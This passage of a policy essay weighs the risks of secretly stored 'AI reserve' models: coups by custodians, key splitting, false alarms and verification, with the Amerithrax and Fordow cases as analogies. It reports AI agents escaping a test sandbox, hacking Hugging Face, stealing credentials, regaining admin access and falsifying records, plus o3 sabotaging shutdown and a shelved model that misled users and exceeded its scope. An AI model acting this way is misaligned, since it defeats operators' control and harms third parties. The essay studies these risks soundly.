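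People with exclusive access to a hidden AI could use it to hack into an army's autonomous weapons and turn them against the government. They could have AI design new weapons and have robots build them in secret. They could also use more conventional methods and have AI plan their political strategy, write their propaganda and look for weaknesses in the constitution. They might not have to defeat a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

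A reserve would give its custodians a capable model that nobody else monitors. Forethought wants developers to log and review how people use their models, and suggests that access to a model without built-in restrictions could require several people's permission. Custodians alone in an isolated room could escape both controls. Forethought's study also relies on employees, legislators and auditors knowing what the best models can do and who is using them. They could not raise the alarm about a reserve they did not know existed.

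In ordinary times, though, a reserve does not give its custodians exclusive access in Forethought's sense. Developers usually have a better model than the one in a frozen reserve, and a refreshed reserve at best matches what their own staff use. Plotters gain much less from a model that is no better than the ones defending against them. But after a disaster, the custodians may have the only capable AI still running, because people have shut down the data centres to contain a rogue system. Even an old model could then give them a great advantage. Forethought also expects scrutiny to weaken in a crisis, so others would be least able to check the custodians at the time the reserve gave them the most power.

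Compute is harder to get. Forethought describes a leading project running millions of AI systems in parallel. The 10,000-chip reserve considered earlier could run 625 copies of a trillion-weight model. Even if each copy worked on 100 tasks at once, the reserve would handle only 62,500 tasks, and a two-server reserve would handle about 100. Either reserve seems far too small to invent and build a secret army. Either might be enough for hacking or advising plotters, where the model's quality probably matters more than the number of copies.

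A reserve also contains no soldiers, robots or factories. Hacking autonomous weapons would help the custodians only if an army already depended on such weapons, and they would have to connect an isolated machine to a network, where someone might notice it. But some custodians' ordinary jobs may give them what the reserve lacks. A head of state commands troops, and the chief executive of an AI company may control several data centres. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters, and an owner who wanted custodians with the standing to act in an emergency might well choose the same people. Judges or retired engineers would be safer, though perhaps less able to use the reserve well.

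A secret loyalty in a stored model could cause harm during the recovery. Suppose a senior developer had trained the model to favour him. It would be harmless in storage, but after a disaster people might use it to check damaged systems and write software for new ones, and it could plant the same loyalty in each of them. Forethought describes loyalties being passed on in this way within a company, where each generation of models helps to build the next.

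The study recommends independent audits of a model's internals, training data and code to find hidden loyalties, but these are hard to arrange without revealing the reserve. It also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and keeping copies of it in several safe places. This suits a frozen reserve, whose weights should not change, because any alteration would change the fingerprint. A match shows that nobody has altered the model since its training, but the developer could have planted a hidden loyalty before the fingerprint was taken.

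A reserve could also make a coup harder. Forethought advises never leaving a dangerous capability with a single actor, and recommends sharing access among auditors, government safety institutes and different branches of government. If a developer's leaders tried to monopolise frontier AI, a second copy held independently could weaken their monopoly. An older model with a well-documented history might also help auditors find loyalties planted in later models. These benefits require custodians who do not answer to the developer's leaders. A reserve controlled by the chief executive would only add to that person's power.

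### Custodians who mean well

Most custodians would presumably never consider a coup, but they could still wrongly open a reserve because they misjudged whether the benefits would outweigh the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when each of several people can take a step alone, the step gets taken more often than it should, even if they all care only about the common good.

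In their model, the step has a true value *V*, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*, the chance that one person wrongly takes a harmful step is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*),

and the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

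The model does not require anyone to be biased. The person with the highest estimate decides for everybody, and the larger the group, the further that estimate is likely to be above the true value. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of acting, *V*, is −1, a single person wrongly acts about 16% of the time. In a group of four, at least one person does so about half the time.

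Suppose that in some crisis each of five custodians independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to open the reserve. If any one of them can open it alone, the chance of a wrongful opening is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If three have to agree, it is about 0.1%.

Custodians who understood the problem could partly correct for it without talking to each other, by each refusing to act unless the case looked clearly better than break-even. Where true values vary as much as the errors do, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two people should each require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and four people an estimate of at least 1. But setting the right threshold typically requires some idea of how many others could act, and an owner who fears betrayal has a reason to keep custodians from learning about one another. A majority vote does nearly as well in the model as knowing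 the true value, but custodians can't hold a vote unless they can find each other.

The same reasoning applies to states. If five of them each hid a reserve, the world's safety would depend on the least cautious one, and they could not agree on a common rule without admitting that the reserves existed. A vote among the custodians of a single reserve may also be biased in favour of using it, because people who think hidden reserves are dangerous are unlikely to volunteer to look after one. Bostrom and colleagues note that this bias can arise when a vote is limited to those able to take a step, since people who thought the step a bad idea may never have acquired the ability.

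*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support the worry. Bostrom and colleagues themselves accept that more deference to the majority might not have led to better outcomes in the past. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his cleared colleagues would presumably have opposed the leak. The objection is a good defence of a custodian who reveals a hidden reserve to a legislature, because others can then decide what to do about it, but a poor defence of one who switches the reserve on and takes that decision away from them.

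### Splitting the key

The five-share key from the discussion of theft can also require three custodians to agree. The standard way to split a key, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. The owner treats the key to the encrypted weights as a number, picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and gives each of the five custodians one point on the curve. Any three of them can work out the curve and read off the key, but two cannot, because every possible key fits some parabola through their two points.

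The drawback is a less reliable reserve. Suppose that after a disaster the owner's plan has a 70% chance of reaching each custodian, independently of the others. The table compares the reserve's reliability with the risk of wrongful opening, again assuming each custodian errs 5% of the time.

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance of wrongful opening | Chance of reaching enough custodians |
|---|---|---|
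| 1 | 23% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 17% |

Requiring two shares instead of one removes nine-tenths of the risk of wrongful opening and lowers reliability by only three percentage points. Requiring a third share lowers reliability by another 13 points. Custodians may also refuse when they should agree, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each custodian within reach had a 10% chance of failing to recognise a real emergency, custodians would assemble three shares only 73% of the time.

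An owner could improve both figures by appointing more people. With nine custodians, any four of whom could open the reserve, the chance of wrongful opening would be 0.06% and the chance of reaching four of them would be 97%. They would not all need to know where the reserve was, but all nine would know it existed, and any of them could reveal it. Adding custodians is therefore much easier for an owner who has already disclosed the reserve.

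The table's figures are optimistic because they depend on the custodians erring and becoming unreachable independently. If all five relied on one telephone network, so that either all or none could be reached, the chance of reaching three would fall to 70%, and so would the chance of reaching one. Custodians who owe their jobs to the same person may also vote as that person wishes. Even a 1% chance that one leader could command three shares would be about nine times the 0.1% in the table.

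The lock may not bind the owner, because whoever creates the key knows it before splitting it and could keep a copy. Forethought says that security must hold against even the most senior insiders. To prevent copying, a sealed device could generate the key, split it and erase the original in front of independent witnesses. Shared international custody could provide such witnesses, but it would reveal the reserve to other governments.

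Splitting the key also controls only who can open the reserve. Once the model is running, one person could give it instructions that the others never approved. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests that large groups of systems should act only on orders that several people have approved, and an owner could apply the same rule to a reserve. The hardware could also lock itself again after a day unless three custodians renewed their permission, though this would not stop anyone from running a copy that someone had already taken off-site.

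Despite these gaps, a split key is worth having. Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they came across an easy chance. Requiring three people to open a reserve makes this harder, because an opportunist would have to conspire with two others instead of acting alone.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Another 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution, and one mail-sorting centre stayed closed for more than three years. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, sent the letters alone. If so, he used anthrax from the laboratory's own stock, although his job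 was to help protect people from it.

An FBI agent's affidavit identified Ivins as the custodian of a large flask, labelled RMR-1029, of highly purified spores that shared some genetic mutations with the spores in the letters. According to the Justice Department, he had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which he had not usually done before and did not do afterwards, and he could not explain why. The department also saw a motive. Ivins had spent more than 20 years on anthrax vaccines and feared that the programme was about to end, and the attacks revived it. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

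The FBI asked the National Academies to review the science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the mailed spores having come from Ivins's flask but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen separately in another batch. If the spores did come from the flask, somebody must have first grown a new batch from its contents. The committee found no scientific basis for judging what skills the sender needed, or whether the preparation took two days or several months. It took no view on Ivins's guilt and did not assess the rest of the investigation.

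The case is therefore only a probable precedent. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists isolated in Texas in 1981 and which has caused no other recorded natural outbreak. Laboratories around the world later obtained samples. The spores in the letters very likely came from a laboratory's stock, even if not from the flask at Fort Detrick, but the sender might have been a thief rather than a custodian. Other evidence suggests that insiders are the greater worry. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

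If the Justice Department was right, Ivins needed no accomplice. A small sample was enough to grow more spores, much as one copy of a model's weights is enough to make others. The custodian of any emergency stock might also come to share his alleged motive. Custodians spend years preparing for a danger that others may stop taking seriously, and an incident would prove that their work mattered.

Knowing who had used which rooms helped the investigators. They had treated another former researcher at the laboratory, Steven Hatfill, as a person of interest, but cleared him after concluding that he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept. Even so, the investigation took seven years and more than 600,000 hours of work. If someone misused a hidden reserve, investigators might not know the reserve existed, let alone who could open it.

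A lock that needed three people could have stopped any one scientist from being alone with the flask, but it would have made everyday research very slow. Nobody does everyday research with a frozen reserve, so its owner can require three people with little inconvenience until the emergency comes. The exceptions are tests and, in a refreshed reserve, the arrival of a new model. The weights may be unlocked on those days, and the owner again has to trust whoever is in the room.

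## Could a reserve be switched on too early?

Requiring three custodians to agree protects a reserve against one person's bad judgement, but not against misleading evidence that all of them see. If five honest, authorised custodians receive the same false alarm, they may all decide to open the reserve.

Switching on a reserve too early could do serious damage. An AI sent to hunt an escaped system would probably have to break into other people's computers. The owners would see an attack by an unknown AI, and nobody could reassure them without revealing the reserve. A foreign government might blame a rival. The custodians of another hidden reserve might mistake the intrusion for the escape they had been preparing for, and switch theirs on. Even if the mistake did no other harm, the reserve would lose its isolation and perhaps its secrecy, which could leave it useless in a real emergency.

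### What counts as a warning

In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply a Cold War intelligence method to AI. Analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving forces, and then watched for it. In the paper, an "indicator" is an AI behaviour that could signal a coming loss of control, and an "indication" is documented evidence of that behaviour.

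It lists seven indicators: scheming (secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply), manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal, and drifting away from safe behaviour. Researchers have already documented all seven, so a custodian can't act just because one appears.

The paper's warning levels are more useful because they also depend on how widespread and how serious the behaviour is. At Level 1 the behaviour appears only in research, and at Level 3 it forms a consistent pattern across several products. Level 4 includes cases that combine three or more indicators with concealment and measurable harm, and systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms. The paper does not say which level applies now. It warns that loss of control may come about in ways nobody foresaw, that a system may already be in wide use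 by Level 4, and that AI can act faster than people respond. These warnings give custodians a reason to act at a lower level, where the evidence is weaker.

Much of the evidence has more than one explanation. In one experiment the paper describes, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. The paper classes this as self-preservation, but training that rewards a model for finishing its task could produce the same result. Clearer instructions also reduced the sabotage in some models. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* describes a more recent case, in which an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist malicious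 instructions.

Experts also disagree about what the term covers. Stix and colleagues warn that without an agreed definition, people may both raise false alarms and miss early signs. In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance that defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the definition does not primarily cover an agent that follows instructions planted by a hacker. To apply it, a custodian would have to know why the agent acted, and investigators may need weeks to find out. In November, Britain's prime minister told a parliamentary committee that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, but the authorities had not yet identified the attackers, according to Associated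 Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good alarm is usually wrong if the event it watches for is rare enough. Suppose that an emergency serious enough to justify opening the reserve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. The custodians' alarm catches 95% of these emergencies, and a false alarm occurs in 2% of the other years. The figures are invented, but the method works for any others. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

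(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.5%.

In 100,000 such years there would be 100 emergencies, and the alarm would catch 95 of them. It would also give 1,998 false alarms. A custodian who opened the reserve at every alarm would be wrong about 21 times for each time they were right.

A second alarm makes a real emergency much more likely if it comes from a signal that is equally accurate and fails for unrelated reasons. The table shows the chance that an emergency is real after one alarm and after two.

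| Yearly chance of an emergency | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 96% |
| 1 in 20 | 71% | 99% |

Waiting for both alarms means missing nearly 10% of real emergencies instead of 5%. That seems a small drawback, but the calculation depends heavily on the yearly chance of an emergency, which nobody knows. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 20 could reasonably act on an alarm that someone who thinks it is much lower should ignore. Custodians who disagree about this chance may therefore never agree on whether to act on an alarm, however carefully they examine it.

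The American air defence command had a false alarm of this kind in November 1979, when a training scenario got into the live system and computers showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked with the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles and found no sign of an attack.

Independent signals are harder to find for AI because several alarms may rely on the same logs, security product or news report. If half of all false alarms on one system also set off the other, two alarms would mean only an 8% chance of a real emergency, not 69%. An AI system could also tamper with the alarms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents gained access to 956 of the company's stored secrets in July, including sensor credentials from its security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to silence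 a real alarm or set off a false one.

### Nine days in July

The same incident shows how long it can take to learn who is behind an attack. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models, including one it did not intend to release, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents escaped that environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

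| July 2026 | What happened | What an outside custodian could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Agents reach the internet and collect exposed passwords | Nothing |
| 11–13 | They break into Hugging Face's production systems | Nothing |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents | An unknown AI attacked one company, which has removed it |
| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Nothing new |
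| 19 | An alert at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity, with no visible link to the attack | Nothing new |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible | Nothing new |
| 21 | OpenAI makes this public | The agents came from a known developer, which is containing them |

The link came from comparing two separate investigations. OpenAI had found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Willison dates OpenAI's earlier enquiry to 16 July, a day before the date in the technical report, but either way OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim.

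On 16 July, a custodian would have had a single alarm with several plausible explanations. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model had powered the agents, or whether someone had tampered with a commercial model or used a freely available one. The attack could have been the work of criminals or a foreign state. Early accounts also understated its size, suggesting that one or two agents had taken part. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, found in August that there had been about 700.

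The custodian should have kept the reserve closed, because Hugging Face had already removed the intruder and there was nothing left for a reserve to fight. Instead, the custodian should have checked that the reserve was intact and the other custodians could be reached, and pressed every large developer to search its own systems for the source. A custodian with a public role in security could have pressed developers openly, but one whose role was secret would have needed to explain their interest.

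It would also have been wrong to relax, because on 19 July, three days after the announcement, agents were still inside OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Hindustan Times' conference that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, and called such events significant losses of control. Under Stix and colleagues' definitions, the incident looks more like a "deviation", since OpenAI and Hugging Face contained it within days.

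A custodian who had promised to open the reserve at Level 4 might have opened it anyway. The agents took resources without permission and worked together to get around controls. OpenAI also found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or falsify records of their cheating. This behavior arguably meets three indicators, along with concealment and real harm. The alarm would have been genuine in that AI agents had acted against their operator's wishes, but ordinary security work was enough to stop them. A reserve is meant for emergencies that nothing else can handle, which must be rarer than loss of control in general.

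OpenAI's staff made the opposite mistake. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test but let the test continue. The company has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. If so, stricter rules for opening a reserve would prevent some false alarms but lead to more missed emergencies.

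### Pressure to act early

Custodians may feel that they can't wait for better evidence. A custodian who suspected that the reserve's location had leaked might switch it on before an escaped AI could destroy it. Nuclear planners call this the "use it or lose it" problem. A frozen reserve also becomes less useful over time, because its model ages while an escaped system may be spreading to more machines. A custodian who expects the reserve to be useless by next year may see a doubtful alarm this year as the last chance to use it.

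A simple rule helps to measure these pressures. Let *p* be the chance that the emergency is real, *B* the good that opening the reserve would do if it is, and *C* the harm if it is not. Opening is better than doing nothing if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

With *p* at 4.5%, opening the reserve at the first alarm is worthwhile on average only if *B* is more than 21 times *C*. Even if *B* is 30 times *C*, waiting for a second independent alarm is better, because it avoids 98% of the mistaken openings and misses only 5% of the real emergencies that set off the first. Opening immediately is better only if, in a real emergency, waiting carries more than about a two-thirds chance of losing the reserve. If *B* is 100 times *C*, a 16% chance of loss is enough to justify opening immediately.

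Secrecy therefore helps, because a well-hidden reserve is less likely to be lost while its custodians wait. Similarly, a government with a submarine at sea has less reason to launch at the first warning. The benefit depends on the custodians' confidence that the location is still secret. They cannot easily check whether it is, and a single rumour could end that confidence in the middle of a crisis.

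### Whether the stored model can be trusted

The calculation so far assumes that the reserve does what its custodians want. If it doesn't, a false alarm could cause the first real escape, because the custodians would respond by giving an unreliable AI a network connection and permission to hack.

The most obvious worry is that the stored model shares the faults of the one it is meant to oppose. OpenAI says that in July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to give themselves administrator access again. Choosing a model from another developer might help, but Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported their models hacking real systems during tests.

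A reserve might also pick up its opponent's behaviour. OpenAI says messages between agents helped cause the July incident by leading other agents away from their assigned goals. An AI that hunts a rogue system has to read what that system leaves behind, and some of it may be intended to influence whoever reads it.

Testing the model before storage is necessary but may not reveal the problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained models to behave deceptively and the behaviour survived later safety training. Some models became better at recognising tests and hiding the behaviour. Results also depend on the software around a model. OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during the hacking test when run with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Owners should therefore store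 and test the whole system, because the weights alone leave out part of what made the model safe.

Some models are in storage because they misbehaved. After the July attack, OpenAI moved the internal model's weights to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It had reported that the whole model family was shut down by 23 July, but found another version still running on 29 July.

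In September 2026 OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* describes the model as better than its predecessor at writing and at handling complex jobs alone. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and carried on with tasks without checking first. Rai (2026) adds in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to exceed its authorised scope. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

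A shelved model like GPT-6.1 Astra could tempt someone building an emergency reserve, because it is powerful and outsiders have had little chance to study it. Nobody has reported that OpenAI put it in one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company hoped to reuse its base model and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would be especially dangerous in a reserve, because custodians in a crisis would depend on the model's own account of what it had found and deleted, and would need it to stop when told.

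An owner can keep a successful model in reserve instead of a failed one, since copying its weights costs almost nothing. A model that has been in public use for a year has had far more testing than any laboratory could give it. But it is also older, and an escaped AI may have had plenty of opportunity to learn its weaknesses.

### Smaller steps and narrower models

Custodians could best limit the danger of false alarms by first releasing only a limited model, for a task that does little harm if the alarm is false. The table applies the rule above to four possible steps. The ratios of harm to benefit are guesses, and the last column assumes the 1 in 1,000 yearly chance and the independent alarms from the earlier example.

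| Step | Harm if mistaken, relative to benefit if right | Certainty needed | Alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read copied logs on an isolated machine | One-hundredth | 1% | 1 |
| Search the owner's own network, with staff approving each change | One-tenth | 9% | 2 |
| Work on other organisations' systems with their consent | Equal | 50% | 2 |
| Hunt the escaped AI across the internet | Ten times | 91% | 3 |

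Hugging Face's experience supports the lowest step. Its staff needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. If the alarm had been false, they would have lost a few hours of computing time. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

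The higher steps are harder to defend. In Willison's timeline, the agents went from their first foothold to controlling several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, so custodians who took a day to approve each step could fall behind. A narrow model may also fail against an adaptive opponent, and custodians who had already opened the reserve might find it easy to remove the model's restrictions when the first steps failed. Rehearsals would help them keep to the plan. The US agencies' guidance recommends drills and severity scoring, but custodians would find it difficult to hold regular drills while hiding what they are practising.

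The low steps also need little secrecy. Hugging Face used a model that anyone can download, and a company could announce that it keeps such a model ready without making the model much less useful. Secrecy matters most for the hunt across the internet, because an escaped AI would have the strongest reason to destroy a system built for that. A false alarm would also do the most harm at this step, and custodians would be least likely to have the evidence they need in time.

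## Can a reserve be told apart from a secret development programme?

An inspector with access to a sealed reserve and its records would have a fair chance of telling it from a covert capability programme. Anyone outside would find it much harder, because both need frontier weights, chips, power, people who can run large models, and a way to keep purchases quiet. The two also become more alike each time the owner updates the reserve.

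Chips bought to run a model can also train one. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Outside analysts estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A reserve of 10,000 chips could repeat it in

2 × 10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 50 million / 10 = 5 million seconds,

or about 58 days. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a run 25 times as large, nearer the scale of the biggest recent ones, would take the same chips about four years. The owner of such a reserve therefore couldn't quickly build a new frontier model from nothing. But the owner already has one, and further training of a finished model takes far less computing. A round that used a twentieth of GPT-4's computation would take three days.

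Even the smallest reserve has enough chips for useful research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The two-server reserve described earlier has 16 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find clusters of that size. He adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a programme would eventually need more chips to move beyond the frontier.

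### How quickly a frozen reserve ages

The research organisation Epoch AI compares "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private, with "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on its index of general ability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the lag stays the same, a model that is the best in the world when its owner puts it in reserve may be matched four months later by one that anyone can download.

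Other measures suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in October, and those skills matter more for a reserve meant to hunt an escaped AI. *How far behind are open models* suggests, from a comparison with private benchmarks, that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Matching an older closed model is also easier than catching the newest. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index where the best closed model scored 60.

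These lags run from the day a closed model comes out. An owner who seals a model before its release gains some extra time, so a free equal arrives after roughly

lag + head start.

With a lag of four to eight months and a head start of three, that is seven to eleven months.

A frozen reserve keeps some of its value once similar models exist elsewhere, because its chips still work and nobody has tampered with its model. But its weights are no longer special, and an escaped AI could study one of the similar models at leisure. A foreign intelligence analyst who discovered two-year-old weights in a closely guarded vault might reasonably doubt the owner's account of it, since either the owner was spending a great deal to protect something of little use or the reserve was not really frozen.

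### What refreshing involves

An owner can refresh a reserve without doing any research. A developer could deliver a finished model twice a year, and technicians could copy it onto the reserve's servers. The owner could also download open-weight models, as Hugging Face did in July when it needed help with its logs. Copying a model requires no training data or research staff, which is the best reply to the argument from ageing. However, downloaded models are months behind the frontier, and any opponent can download them too.

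Testing a reserve can look like secret development. To find out whether a model can hunt an escaped AI, the owner needs a mock network, a second model to play the intruder, and many trials. A team building an AI to attack foreign networks would want much the same equipment. Both sets of test records would show a model breaking into machines and people noting where it failed.

The owner would probably also want to adapt the model. Commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests because of their safeguards. Similar safeguards would hamper a reserve, so its owner has a reason to remove them through training. The owner might then train the model to beat an opponent that changes its methods. The resulting model could be better at hacking and less restrained than anything the developer sells. This would be capability development even if the owner wanted the model only for defence.

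An owner could keep a reserve from becoming a development programme by copying and testing models but never training them, though this would be hard to prove. A digital fingerprint would reveal any training, but only to someone who could compare the stored files with a known original and be sure there was no second set.

A narrow reserve, with a model meant only for reading logs, seems less threatening because it needs fewer chips and no connection to other people's networks. But a general model can do more than its narrow instructions call for, and its owner can quickly change them. Inspectors also can't establish by testing that a model lacks some dangerous skill, because, as Scher notes, nobody can yet put an upper limit on what a model can do. They would do better to check that the weights match those of a small, well-studied model on an approved list. Narrow and frozen reserves can therefore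 avoid much of the suspicion if their owners allow inspections.

### Fordow

In 2009 Iran defended a secret nuclear site by describing it as a reserve. On 21 September it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it was building a second uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment increases the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, can make weakly enriched fuel for power stations or highly enriched material for bombs.

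The new plant was in a mountain tunnel at Fordow, on a military site near Qom. Four days after Iran's letter, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly revealed the plant and called it inconsistent with a peaceful programme. An Iranian source quoted in *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility* objected that Iran had already notified the agency.

Iran gave a fuller explanation in a letter of 28 October, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) quotes. Iran wrote that growing threats of military attack had led it to prepare "contingency centers" for various organisations. According to the letter, its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, was among the threatened targets, so its atomic energy organisation took over one of the centres in the second half of 2007 to allow enrichment to continue after an attack.

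Some of the evidence fitted this account. Inspectors visited in late October, saw every part of the plant and confirmed that it matched the design Iran had given them. It contained no centrifuges yet. *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* (Crail, 2009) reports a further argument from a diplomat familiar with the investigation. Centrifuges work in linked groups, and Iran planned about 190 machines per group at Fordow instead of the 164 it used at Natanz. Iranian officials said they had changed the number to fit the tunnel, which suggested that the tunnel had not been dug for enrichment.

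The plant's size is harder to interpret. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to replace the 50,000 or so that Iran planned at Natanz, but enough to replace about three-quarters of the 3,936 that were enriching uranium there in early November 2009. Its size would also suit a secret weapons programme, since American intelligence judged that 3,000 centrifuges could make enough material for one or two bombs a year. Iran called Fordow a pilot plant, but it already had one at Natanz, designed for only about 1,000 machines.

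The dates raised more doubts. The IAEA had commercial satellite images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several governments told the agency that design work on the plant had begun in 2006, while Iran said its atomic energy organisation had received the site only in the second half of 2007.

Iran also had a legal reason to prefer the later date. In 2003 it had agreed to report any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. In March 2007 it went back to an older rule, which required notice only six months before a plant started operating. A decision in the second half of 2007 would fall under the older rule, if Iran had the right to return to it. The IAEA held that Iran had no such right and had broken its obligations even if its dates were correct.

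Inspectors had photographed the Iranian plant's pipes and sampled its surfaces, but they still did not know what the plant was for. They asked to meet the project manager and the designers, and to see the original engineering drawings. They also wondered what else Iran had not declared. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Iran acknowledged an unspecified number of other prepared centres in its own letter.

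Later evidence favours the Western reading. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, concluded from it that Iran had first planned Fordow to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year. Iran says the archive is fabricated. If it is genuine, Iran's account of the site's origin was false, though Iran may still have come to value Fordow as a fallback by 2009.

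The plant's later use does not settle the question either. In 2009 Iran told inspectors that Fordow would enrich uranium to at most 5%. Iran was enriching to nearly 20% there by early 2012 and to 60% by late 2022, while bombs typically use about 90%. It still denied wanting a bomb. In June 2025 the United States attacked both Natanz and Fordow, the fallback site, so the threat of attack Iran had cited was real.

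The owner of an AI reserve could face the same questions as the owner of a uranium enrichment plant, with less physical evidence to offer. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, and changing a plant's output takes time. A chip that trained a model last month looks the same as one that sat idle, and its owner can switch it between training and sitting idle in an afternoon.

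An owner could prepare for such questions by recording the reserve's purpose at the start. The owner could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the founding documents, which would reveal nothing about them at the time but would later prove that they existed on that date. Scher mentions a related idea, a signed ledger of an organisation's software that could be audited later. Such records would have helped with the dispute over Fordow's dates. They would not prove that the owner was sincere, because a careful deceiver could record two contradictory plans and show inspectors only the innocent one.

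### Biopreparat

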